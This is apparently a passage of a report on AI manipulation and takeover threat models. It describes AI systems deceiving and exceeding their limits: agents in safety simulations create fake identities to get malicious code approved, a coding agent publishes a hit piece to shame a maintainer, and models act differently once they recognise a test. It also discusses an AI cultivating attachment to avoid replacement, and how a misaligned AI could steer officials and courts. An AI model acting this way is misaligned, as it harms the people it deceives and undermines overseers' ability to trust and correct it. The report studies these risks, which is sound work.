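These figures are only a rough guide to manipulation, because a model can deliver malicious code without deceiving a reviewer. Opus 4.8, for example, created a fake identity in 27% of runs but influenced a human reviewer in only 6%. It often ran out of space before the exercise ended, so its rates might have been higher with more space.

A low rate also doesn't necessarily mean that a model is unwilling. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but mostly because it met or expected practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same inclinations might overcome them. This may partly explain why the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that Astra misbehaved more often than its predecessors. However,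 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it might act differently if it thought that real people were involved.

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed, while the institute cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested in 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. If recognising the test explains the improvement, a model could score 0% in a simulation and still manipulate people when it saw no sign of a test.

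Models are also recognising tests more often. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) collects figures from Anthropic's automated audits, which use tools that inspect a model's internal workings. Opus 5 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 32% of transcripts, and the newer Mythos 5.2 did so in 43%. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

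Models also make the opposite mistake. OpenAI found signs that a model thought it was in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal, real-world use, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. A model that wrongly thinks the people it deals with are fictional could deceive them for the same reason Mythos 5 gave.

### A coding agent's public attack

In February 2026, outside any safety test, an AI agent put pressure on Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python. As Willison (2026) describes, an account named crabby-rathbun submitted a small performance improvement that was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

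In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, published on The Shamblog, Shambaugh says an AI agent tried to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting its code. He calls it a first-of-its-kind case of misaligned AI behaviour "in the wild". Shaming someone into reversing a decision is manipulation, and it could become coercion if an agent threatened to publish unless the person gave in.

It is unclear how much a human directed this. The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software, said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before it appeared, and apologised to Shambaugh.

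The operator did choose the agent's purpose, give it its own accounts and leave it largely unsupervised. According to a copy of Shambaugh's later post on Longterm Wiki, the operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. He kept the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

If the operator's account is true, the agent attacked someone because he was blocking its task. Otherwise, the case is ordinary harassment with an AI tool. The July test is better evidence of whether models act this way without being told to, because investigators had complete records of the models' actions and instructions. The February case is useful mainly because it happened in everyday conditions, with an agent that a private individual had set up.

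### From completing a task to seeking power

These cases support a limited version of premise 1. Some chatbots that developers meant to be helpful sought approval, and a model that testers wanted to solve a puzzle within limits ignored those limits. In both cases, the systems pursued something their developers or users would reject, and they started deceiving people without anyone giving them a hostile goal.

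The six-premise argument also requires an AI's influence to accumulate. A system with a sustained plan for power might cultivate people it did not need for its current task, maintain its influence over them afterwards, and hide this from its developers. In July, Mythos 5 did not use the fake accounts for any purpose beyond the exercise. It sought a maintainer's approval because it expected this to lead to the protected data, and there is no sign that it had any further use for him.

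UK AISI found a slightly closer case in the July test. An agent had left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. The means of deception therefore outlasted the run that created them, although the later agents were still working on the same challenge.

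Sceptics can reasonably see this as a fault in how models handle difficult tasks, which developers may be able to correct. An explicit instruction prevented most of the attacks in the replays, and later Claude models rarely attack in simulations. On this view, even frequent deception during tasks is weak evidence that a model would seek power, because the model may be deceiving people only to complete the task.

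But how much power is useful depends on the task. A model that has to find one piece of data needs one approval. Carlsmith expects customers to want AI for long tasks too, and an agent that runs a business for a year could benefit from lasting influence over its managers, its suppliers and the officials who regulate it. The same disregard for limits would then have more serious consequences. No experiment has yet shown whether the behaviour in these short tests would grow into a longer plan, and a system with such a plan would have good reason to behave well whenever it suspected it was being tested.

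## What makes individual people open to manipulation by AI?

People argue less with an AI than they would with a person, and often assume it has no stake in what they decide. A smaller number come to depend on an AI or love it. These tendencies matter for premise 4 because they give an AI influence that does not depend on how good its arguments are. They also matter for premise 5, because people who trust an adviser have little reason to check whether it is steering them.

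### Arguing less with an AI

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot, and others believed they were talking to another participant. A language model wrote the replies in both cases, with instructions to argue against the person's initial view, so any difference between the groups came from what people believed about their partner.

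People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly than those who thought they were talking to a human, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that arguing makes people harder to persuade, because they think of reasons for what they already believe, and that they see little point in arguing with an AI. In pilot studies, people rated AI as less persuadable than humans, and many said that it could not really hold an opinion or that its position was hard-coded.

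When Tomaino and Jung told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or asked them to try to persuade it, people argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The AI also lost its advantage when participants received a message they could not answer. Both results fit the explanation that people argue less with an AI because they think it can't be persuaded. However, the discussions were about when to exercise, which few people care deeply about. People might defend a professional judgment harder, whether a person or an AI challenged it.

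The same habit may partly explain why the AI outperformed champion debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The AI's long, almost instant replies would have been easy to recognise as a machine's, and participants who recognised them may have resisted less.

Tormala and Lu found that people were more receptive to messages opposing their views if they thought an AI had written them (described in Stanford, 2025). Participants saw AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person. That last belief is harmless when true, but a misaligned AI with something to gain from persuading people would also benefit from it.

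Arguing with an AI may not help much either. MIT Sloan reports that when consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned a language model to check its suggestions for a business case, it produced stronger arguments for its original answer the more they challenged it.

### Choices steered by a hidden goal

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) tested people's decisions rather than their opinions. Each of the 233 participants imagined being someone who either had a purchase to make, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, or had an emotional difficulty, such as a conflict with a close friend. They rated four options, one good and three harmful, before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with an assistant built on GPT-4o.

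One version of the assistant tried to help. A second had a hidden goal: it earned 100 points for steering the person to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones and none for the good one. A third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

| Assistant | Switched to a harmful option (financial) | Switched to a harmful option (emotional) | Switched to the good option (financial) | Switched to the good option (emotional) |
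|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for the financial choices, 62.3% with the hidden goal and 35.8% with the helpful assistant. That gap is about 27 percentage points instead of 33, which is still large.

The list of tactics did not lead more people to harmful options, but it may have made the assistant's hidden goal easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of people whose assistant had both a hidden goal and the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being prompted, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only the hidden goal. Most people in both groups still called the assistant helpful. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10% of either group mentioned an ulterior motive,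 not significantly more than among people who used the helpful assistant. An AI trying to avoid suspicion would therefore have reason to leave out these standard tactics.

These choices were hypothetical and the products had no brand names, so participants lost nothing by choosing badly and had no experience of the products to draw on. Real shoppers can also read reviews elsewhere. However, Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental or physical health conditions, who might have been easier to steer.

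In the financial scenarios, people with lower self-esteem made more harmful switches. So did people who were unemployed or trusted AI more, but those links were weak enough to be due to chance. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) also links susceptibility to trust in AI, agreeableness and extraversion. More surprisingly, it links susceptibility to a high "need for cognition" (enjoying effortful thought). This makes some sense if AI persuades mainly by supplying information, because people who enjoy thinking may pay more attention to it.

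### A week of friendly messages

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then recommends a fraudulent investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them trafficking victims. They mapped the staffing of one operation and found that 87% of the staff spent their time on the early conversations that find victims and win their trust.

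The researchers then simulated the trust-building stage. For seven days, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they thought were human, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One was a university staff member with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent that made small typing errors, split up its messages and waited before replying. Both partners kept the relationship friendly, not romantic.

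On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of volunteers (about ten people) and the human persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also said they trusted the AI more, and they sent it most of their messages. When it forgot someone's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and people accepted the excuse. One volunteer, who said afterwards "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real", had suspected that the replies came from an AI but believed its story about typing between work projects.

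The result is suggestive at best. The difference was only about six people, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The two partners recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, which could explain some of the gap. The human partners also lacked the months of practice that real scammers have, and installing an app is a much smaller step than handing over savings.

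Here the AI gained trust by claiming to be human, while in Tomaino's experiments people lowered their guard because they thought they were talking to a machine. An AI willing to lie could claim whichever identity suited its target.

Scammers also look for people who have money, are lonely and show little scepticism, and they drop anyone who keeps expressing doubts. Language models can learn to select targets in a similar way. Williams and Carroll found that their models manipulated only the most vulnerable simulated users. But the insiders told Gressel and colleagues that senior human specialists always handled the final request for money, because they considered it too important to delegate. A misaligned AI that needed someone to break a rule would have to handle the equivalent request itself.

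### Deference in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar weaknesses in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers used a tool that summarises patterns so that they didn't need to read individual chats.

They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. This is narrower than the lasting disempowerment in premise 6. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could distort their beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It could distort their value judgments by pressing them to put economic needs above the nature they care about. It could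 also distort their actions by drafting a public comment that misstates their position.

Transcripts seldom show what a person really values, so the researchers measured "disempowerment potential", or whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. One AI model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counted as severe. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

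| What the conversation could distort | Rate of severe cases | A typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms that the user is a victim of organised surveillance |
| Values | 1 in 2,100 | Claude declares a partner "toxic" and the user accepts the verdict |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Claude scripts personal messages and the user sends them unchanged |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

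Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The study counts conversations, so it can't show how many people this would affect. The severe cases are probably concentrated among far fewer people than they would be if they occurred at random. If they did occur at random, someone who had 500 conversations in a year would have about a 32% chance of at least one.

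The researchers also looked for four "amplifying factors", which are not harmful in themselves but might make harm more likely. Anthropic, which published a summary of the research, gives the rates of severe cases:

- vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis: about 1 in 300 conversations
- attachment, such as treating Claude as a romantic partner: 1 in 1,200
- reliance, such as being unable to get through the day without it: 1 in 2,500
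- authority projection, such as calling it "Master" and asking permission for basic decisions: 1 in 3,900

Disempowerment potential generally became more common as each factor became more severe.

### Ratings, trends and what the transcripts cannot show

Rated conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were worse than average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice against their own values, for example by sending messages it had drafted. But ratings were still better than average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. This may be because people notice when a message backfires, but can go on mistaking a false belief for an insight. Ratings are therefore a poor way to detect these problems, and risky to train on.

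In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain this, because the share also rose within the riskiest topics. But different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more comfortable discussing their problems. Complaints about simple mistakes may also have become rarer as models improved, so that personal conversations made up more of the sample.

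The study does not establish how much harm occurred. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of the December conversations, and signs that a user had taken an action they regretted appeared in 0.018%. Those figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never go back to tell it. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, and they saw only conversations with Claude.

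The study shows that some people already hand their decisions to an AI. Anthropic writes that these users "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask what to do and Claude obliges, so the study is not evidence that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own. But a misaligned AI in the same position would only have to give these people different answers to steer their decisions.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

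Some of the attached users in Sharma and colleagues' data kept files to preserve an AI partner's identity between conversations, and were distressed at the thought of losing the partner. Attachment of this kind helped put OpenAI under public pressure in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, many under the slogan "keep4o". Some preferred GPT-4o's writing, and others described losing a friend or partner. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

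In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Supporters again campaigned to keep it, but this time OpenAI retired it anyway.

There is no evidence that GPT-4o sought any of this, but its users' affection kept it in ChatGPT for about six more months, and a system that aimed to avoid replacement could try to cultivate the same feeling deliberately. Such protection can be limited, however. Keeping an old model available to paying customers was a small concession, and OpenAI ended it when it decided that too few people were using the model. A company with evidence that a model was dangerous would have a much stronger reason to ignore the protests.

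### Wariness, and who needs to be wary

Most people who use AI show few of these weaknesses. Anthropic found no meaningful disempowerment potential in the vast majority of conversations. Deference is also often sensible, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, participants stayed partly anchored to their first opinions even after repeated arguments from an AI. In Sabour and colleagues' study, participants were harder to steer on emotional matters, where they could draw on their own experience, than on choices between unfamiliar products.

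Wariness among most people offers less protection against an AI that can search for the few who are lonely, in crisis or unusually trusting. However, those few will seldom control a data centre or approve a budget.

The low rates for technical conversations offer limited reassurance about the agent seeking more servers, even though it would mostly discuss technical matters with the engineer. Sharma and colleagues filtered out purely technical exchanges, assuming they had little bearing on disempowerment. If an AI slightly exaggerated how many servers a company needed, the conversation would look like ordinary technical help, and the filter could well have removed it.

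## Which weaknesses of institutions could an AI exploit?

Officials who control budgets, weapons or data centres rarely decide alone. Colleagues give them second opinions, opponents challenge their evidence, members of the public can object, and they usually have time to check a doubtful claim. These safeguards fail if the second opinion comes from the same source as the first, if one source selects all the evidence, if the objections don't come from real people, or if stopping to check means losing to a rival. These problems are older than AI, but AI could make each of them worse.

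### Shared advisers

Suppose nine ministries each ask an adviser whether a project is safe, and the government follows the majority. Each adviser is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time, because at least five advisers have to be wrong at once. If all nine ministries instead rely on one AI model with the same error rate, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, because every ministry gets the same answer.

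This can happen even if only some of the ministries use the same model. In the table, some advisers repeat one shared model's answer and the rest judge independently, but each adviser is still wrong 20% of the time.

| Advisers who rely on the shared model | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 or more | 20% |

Once five advisers share a model, the other four can't outvote it.

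These figures apply to accidental errors, but a misaligned AI could choose when to be wrong. It might give excellent advice for years, then mislead every ministry that used it about the one project that mattered to its goals. Copies of the model could do this without communicating, since they would have the same goals and would probably answer the same question in the same way.

Consulting models from several companies helps less than one might expect, because the models tend to be wrong on the same questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. A majority vote of the models was right 72% of the time, hardly better than the best single model. If the models had erred independently, the vote would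 have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes. For *n* advisers whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the formula is:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise it above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. On the same measure, human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 across three sets of questions, so people's errors also overlap, but less than the models' do.

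Other tests have found similar overlaps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so the overlap may grow as models improve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure, 87%, for questions about Colombian law. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of those questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%.

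*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including some of the strongest available in June 2026. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate Chen predicted from how often pairs of models failed together. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) cautions that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one tests. Any group of advisers, human or AI, will tend to fail together on hard questions. Kohli accounted for shared difficulty and found that it explained only about 7% of the shortfall in accuracy, though the share rose with a finer measure of difficulty.

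Kim and colleagues also simulated how overlapping judgments among models could affect hiring. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates whom every firm was right to reject, so not all of the difference is error. But an applicant whom the models wrongly marked down would have had trouble getting an interview anywhere.

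Relying on similar advice caused problems for institutions long before language models. Banks that used similar risk models before the 2008 financial crisis had investments that looked diverse but lost value together. AI extends this problem across different kinds of institutions, because the same model can advise a bank, its regulator and a journalist who covers both.

Errors shared by AI models matter only if people adopt them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. It found no sign that these errors had spread to Metaculus, a forecasting website, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, beyond what people and models would both have learned from events. However, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as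 the one it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters, who were much more accurate than the models, had little reason to copy them.

People with less expertise may be more easily led. In an experiment described in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), AI advice made participants' choices more alike. Part of this effect was harmless, because the advice also reduced errors on questions with a right answer.

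An institution can protect itself by choosing advisers that fail on different questions, which Chen found matters more than adding models. It can also be suspicious of too much agreement. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a formula for how often a panel of independent advisers should split with at least two on each side. Nine such advisers who are each right 80% of the time should split this way on 56% of questions. Nine ministries that almost never disagreed on hard questions would therefore have reason to check whether they were all consulting the same source. On any single question, though, an institution can't tell from unanimity alone whether the panel is right.

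### Control over what decision-makers see

An AI adviser could also mislead a decision-maker by controlling the evidence that reaches them. People worried about AI persuasion have described a scenario in which a politician's AI assistant tries to make her distrust a human adviser who has worked for her for years. The assistant tells her that he is secretly working against her. Her chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is often away and leaves much of his work to an AI. A think tank publishes a critical report on his past recommendations, which an AI helped to fabricate. Emails arrive from constituents demanding action on an issue he told her to ignore, and some of the constituents don't exist. When she asks the assistant for the case in his defence, it gives her the weakest arguments.

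The politician has sensible reasons to believe the assistant. It has usually been right, and she suffered badly after she once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill. She also believes that several sources have independently confirmed the story. The scenario only requires an AI that could convince her of something surprising that she can't easily check, rather than something absurd.

Mistaking repetition for confirmation can greatly change her conclusion. Suppose she first thinks there is a 5% chance that her adviser is disloyal, then receives six reports, each three times as likely if he is disloyal as if he is loyal. If the reports are independent, she should now be about 97% sure that he is disloyal. If all six repeat a single claim from the assistant, they count as one report, and she should be only about 14% sure. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which people often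 made this mistake, treating related evidence as independent.

Sceptics reply that politicians already depend on advisers with their own agendas. Human experts often exaggerate threats in their own field or let their politics influence their advice, and politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little, yet democracies have survived. Sceptics therefore see a biased AI as one more unreliable expert. They also argue that AI companies would probably control what their systems say about the most important questions, such as whether AI is dangerous.

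Defenders of the scenario answer that a human expert reaches few decision-makers, who do most of their own thinking and also hear from the expert's rivals. An AI could advise thousands of officials at once and act as each one's assistant, summarising documents and deciding which messages deserve attention. It would therefore influence how criticism of the AI reached them. Many small decisions could add up to a catastrophe even if no single one was catastrophic.

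The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The sceptics accept that the comparison with human experts would no longer hold if events became so fast or complicated that officials couldn't follow the arguments even with help. They would call this problem excessive deference to a competent machine, not persuasion. The label doesn't affect the six-premise argument, since a misaligned AI would gain influence either way. The important question is whether officials keep sources of information that the AI does not control.

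Governments are adopting AI quickly. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's networks, and that leading models would soon run on all of those networks, classified and unclassified. This would put the models where important decisions are made, though it doesn't show how much officers rely on them.

### False evidence in a police report and in court

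A case in Britain shows how an AI's mistake can reach an official decision. In October 2025, West Midlands Police advised a local safety group on whether fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match against Aston Villa in Birmingham. On 16 October the group recommended giving them no tickets. After public criticism it decided to reconsider, and the police gave it a written report on 24 October. The report contained the AI's mistake, a reference to a November 2023 match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

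Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, wrote in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) that someone involved had told inspectors the match came from a search with Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant. The chief constable had told Parliament that the force had not used AI for the report, but he later admitted in a letter to MPs that it had (*West Midlands police admit AI error*, Computing).

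The AI played a small part in the affair. The invented match was one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke identified in the report, and most of the others exaggerated or misrepresented trouble at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam. For example, the report stated that Maccabi fans had thrown innocent people into a river, but Dutch police said that the person thrown into the water was a Maccabi supporter. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment. The group made its original recommendation eight days before it received the report, although Cooke thinks the inaccuracies would already have been in the police commanders' minds.

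The invented match got into the report because people did not check it. Some of the report's material bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the officer responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. In August 2026 the police watchdog (IOPC, 2026) announced that it was investigating the former chief constable and four others. It is examining an allegation that a staff member found false information through AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Copilot had no known interest in whether the fans were banned, but an AI that wanted them banned could have supplied the same invented match, which would have fit what the force already believed.

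Courts have had a similar problem with lawyers who cite cases that an AI invented. The barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected or confirmed UK examples by late October 2026 (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports a narrower count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which found at least 25 court cases that year affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had made up and attributed to a senior judge.

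Checking one AI's answer with another can make matters worse. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), immigration judges in the Upper Tribunal looked into a case called Horleston, which a lawyer had cited but which did not exist. When they asked Google's AI about it, it named the judges who had supposedly decided the case. The names changed with the wording of the question, but all were real judges who had been sitting in the right court at the time.

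Human colleagues can be unreliable too. Readers noticed false quotations from earlier judgments in a Scottish employment tribunal's ruling on the case of Sandie Peggie, and many people suspected that the judge had used AI. Official enquiries found that he had not. *Judge Kemp denies use of AI in Peggie judgment* (Scottish Legal News) reports that the quotations came from his correspondence with another judge. The tribunal's certificate of correction (2025) replaced one of the affected paragraphs. This supports the sceptics' point that trusted advisers have always passed on errors, and that institutions can often correct them.

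Courts are unusually good at finding such errors because each side has a reason to check the other's claims. The Upper Tribunal's judicial review form also now requires lawyers to sign a statement that every case they cite exists, can be found and supports their argument, and a lawyer who signs falsely can expect to face a regulator. The statement would do little about an AI that cited only real cases but left out the ones that hurt its side. An opposing lawyer could point out the missing cases in court, but there is no opposing lawyer in a minister's private briefing.

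### Procedures that assume people are taking part

Some institutions measure public opinion by counting or reading what people send them. For example, a government agency asks for comments on a proposed rule, and a parliament considers debating a petition that has enough signatures. The number of responses is informative partly because each one takes effort. If one person or machine can produce thousands of them, the number is almost useless as a measure of public opinion.

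Automated comments were a problem before modern language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted about 8.5 million in support of the repeal, and a college student who opposed it had used software to submit 7.7 million.

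Modern AI makes such campaigns harder to spot because a language model can give each invented person a different job, opinion and writing style, whereas older software tended to repeat the same few sentences. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns that groups of AI agents could work together while imitating how people behave in communities.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) builds on earlier work to define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that keep partly stable identities or roles, share information, adapt to how people respond, and pursue a common goal with some independence from human operators. This definition excludes ordinary networks of automated accounts and distinct personas that people direct closely. The parts of such a system are starting to appear, but there is no proof yet that fully autonomous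 swarms are widely used.

The closest documented case of an AI doing this for a goal of its own is the July 2026 incident described earlier, in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to make malicious code look safe. The attempt failed because the maintainer had to approve the code and never did. A procedure that accepted any change with five supporters would have been much easier to exploit.

Official procedures can also be easier for an AI to exploit than social media. The fake accounts in earlier sections mostly failed because nobody paid attention to them, but an agency that invites comments may have a duty to consider them. If an AI sent 100,000 different comments and an official spent five minutes on each, reading them all would take more than four years of full-time work. The agency might then use an AI to summarise the comments, and that AI would control what officials saw.

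Documents raise the same problem as comments. In October 2026 the Upper Tribunal issued guidance on fraudulent appeals after it received convincing bank statements, residence cards, and birth and death certificates that were not genuine. The judges warned that AI's ability to generate such material could threaten the whole appeal system, as Rose (2026) reports in *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns*. They did not establish that AI had made these documents.

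The fraud also depended on judges assuming that the Home Office, the government department that could have challenged the evidence, had seen it. Evidence often arrived shortly before a decision without a copy going to the Home Office, and judges allowed appeals without knowing this. When the tribunal compared its records, it found that apparently unconnected people had used the same email addresses. A more careful forger, human or AI, would have given each applicant a separate address.

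Agencies can limit the damage by checking participants' identities, or by judging comments on their content rather than their number. Checking identities makes it harder to create fake participants, but it also discourages some real people, particularly those with a reason to stay anonymous. Judging content works well when officials can verify a comment's claims, but less well when they want to know how many people care, because even careful reading can't show whether a sincere-looking letter came from a person.

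### Competition that punishes caution

Many of these problems would be less serious if officials and companies took more time to check, but competition can make that expensive. In July 2007 Chuck Prince, the head of the bank Citigroup, told the Financial Times that it had to keep dancing as long as the music was playing, meaning it would keep funding risky deals while its rivals did. He resigned four months later as the bank's losses on mortgage investments grew.

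The same pressure could apply to AI advice. In an invented example, two firms compete for contracts that each bring $50,000 in profit, and both use an AI to prepare their bids. The AI makes a serious mistake in 1% of bids. If a bid with a mistake wins, the firm loses $1 million, so mistakes cost an average of $10,000 per contract won. Checking the AI's work would catch every mistake but takes a day, and clients accept whichever bid arrives first. If both firms are equally fast, each wins half the contracts. The table gives a firm's average profit for each contract on offer.

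| | Rival checks | Rival does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Firm checks | $25,000 | $0 |
| Firm does not check | $40,000 | $20,000 |

Each firm earns more by not checking, whatever its rival does. So both skip the check and earn $20,000, although they would earn $25,000 if both checked.

The result depends on how reliable the AI seems. If it made serious mistakes in more than 2.5% of bids, a firm whose rival checked would do better to check too. Competition therefore discourages checking most when an AI has a good record. A misaligned AI could exploit this by making very few mistakes until it had a reason to deceive both firms at once. The firms' estimate of a 1% error rate would be accurate until then and would give them no warning.

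There is little direct evidence that competition is already making institutions defer to AI, but experiments suggest that people readily give up caution when AI advice is available. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five experiments in which participants could decline to answer questions. Access to AI advice almost ended their willingness to decline, even though the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have abandoned their own correct answers.

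When participants were rewarded for accuracy, they asked the AI for advice less often, declined to answer somewhat more often and made fewer mistakes, but they were still much less willing to admit ignorance than people who had no AI. Whether competition does harm therefore depends on what it rewards. Metaculus forecasters compete to be accurate, which may be part of why Spiro found no sign that they had absorbed the models' errors. A firm that wins by answering first, or a politician who has to respond before the evening news, has less reason to be careful.

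A rule that applies to all competitors can remove the advantage of skipping checks. The Upper Tribunal's signed statement does this for lawyers, provided that the tribunal catches those who sign without checking, because a careful firm's rivals must then spend time on checks too. Rival armies have no authority above them to enforce such a rule, so a general who waits for a person to confirm an AI's warning can't be sure that the other side is also waiting.

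## Why might these weaknesses be hard to predict or detect?

Premise 5, that people do not notice the steering and correct it in time, rests on two claims. The first is that nobody can list in advance all the weaknesses an AI might exploit, and the second is that people would not notice an AI exploiting them. Either can be true without the other. A homeowner may not foresee a burglar coming in through the roof but will still notice that the television is gone. A casino knows how card counting works and can still fail to spot a skilled card counter. Past cases support the claim about prediction better than the claim about detection.

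### The argument from search

Defenders usually prepare for tricks they have seen or can imagine. An attacker that tries very many approaches and keeps the ones that work may find tricks that no defender thought of, even if it doesn't understand why they work.

But having many possibilities helps an attacker only if some of them work and it can learn which ones do. A chess program gets clear feedback because the rules determine who won, whereas feedback in persuasion is noisy. A manager might refuse a request because the argument was weak, because she had lost part of her budget that morning, or because she was tired. Some sceptics conclude that there is a low limit to how skilled a persuader can become, and that successful politicians and salespeople owe much to timing, finding the right audience and making many attempts. An AI that experimented on real people would also risk a complaint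 each time it failed.

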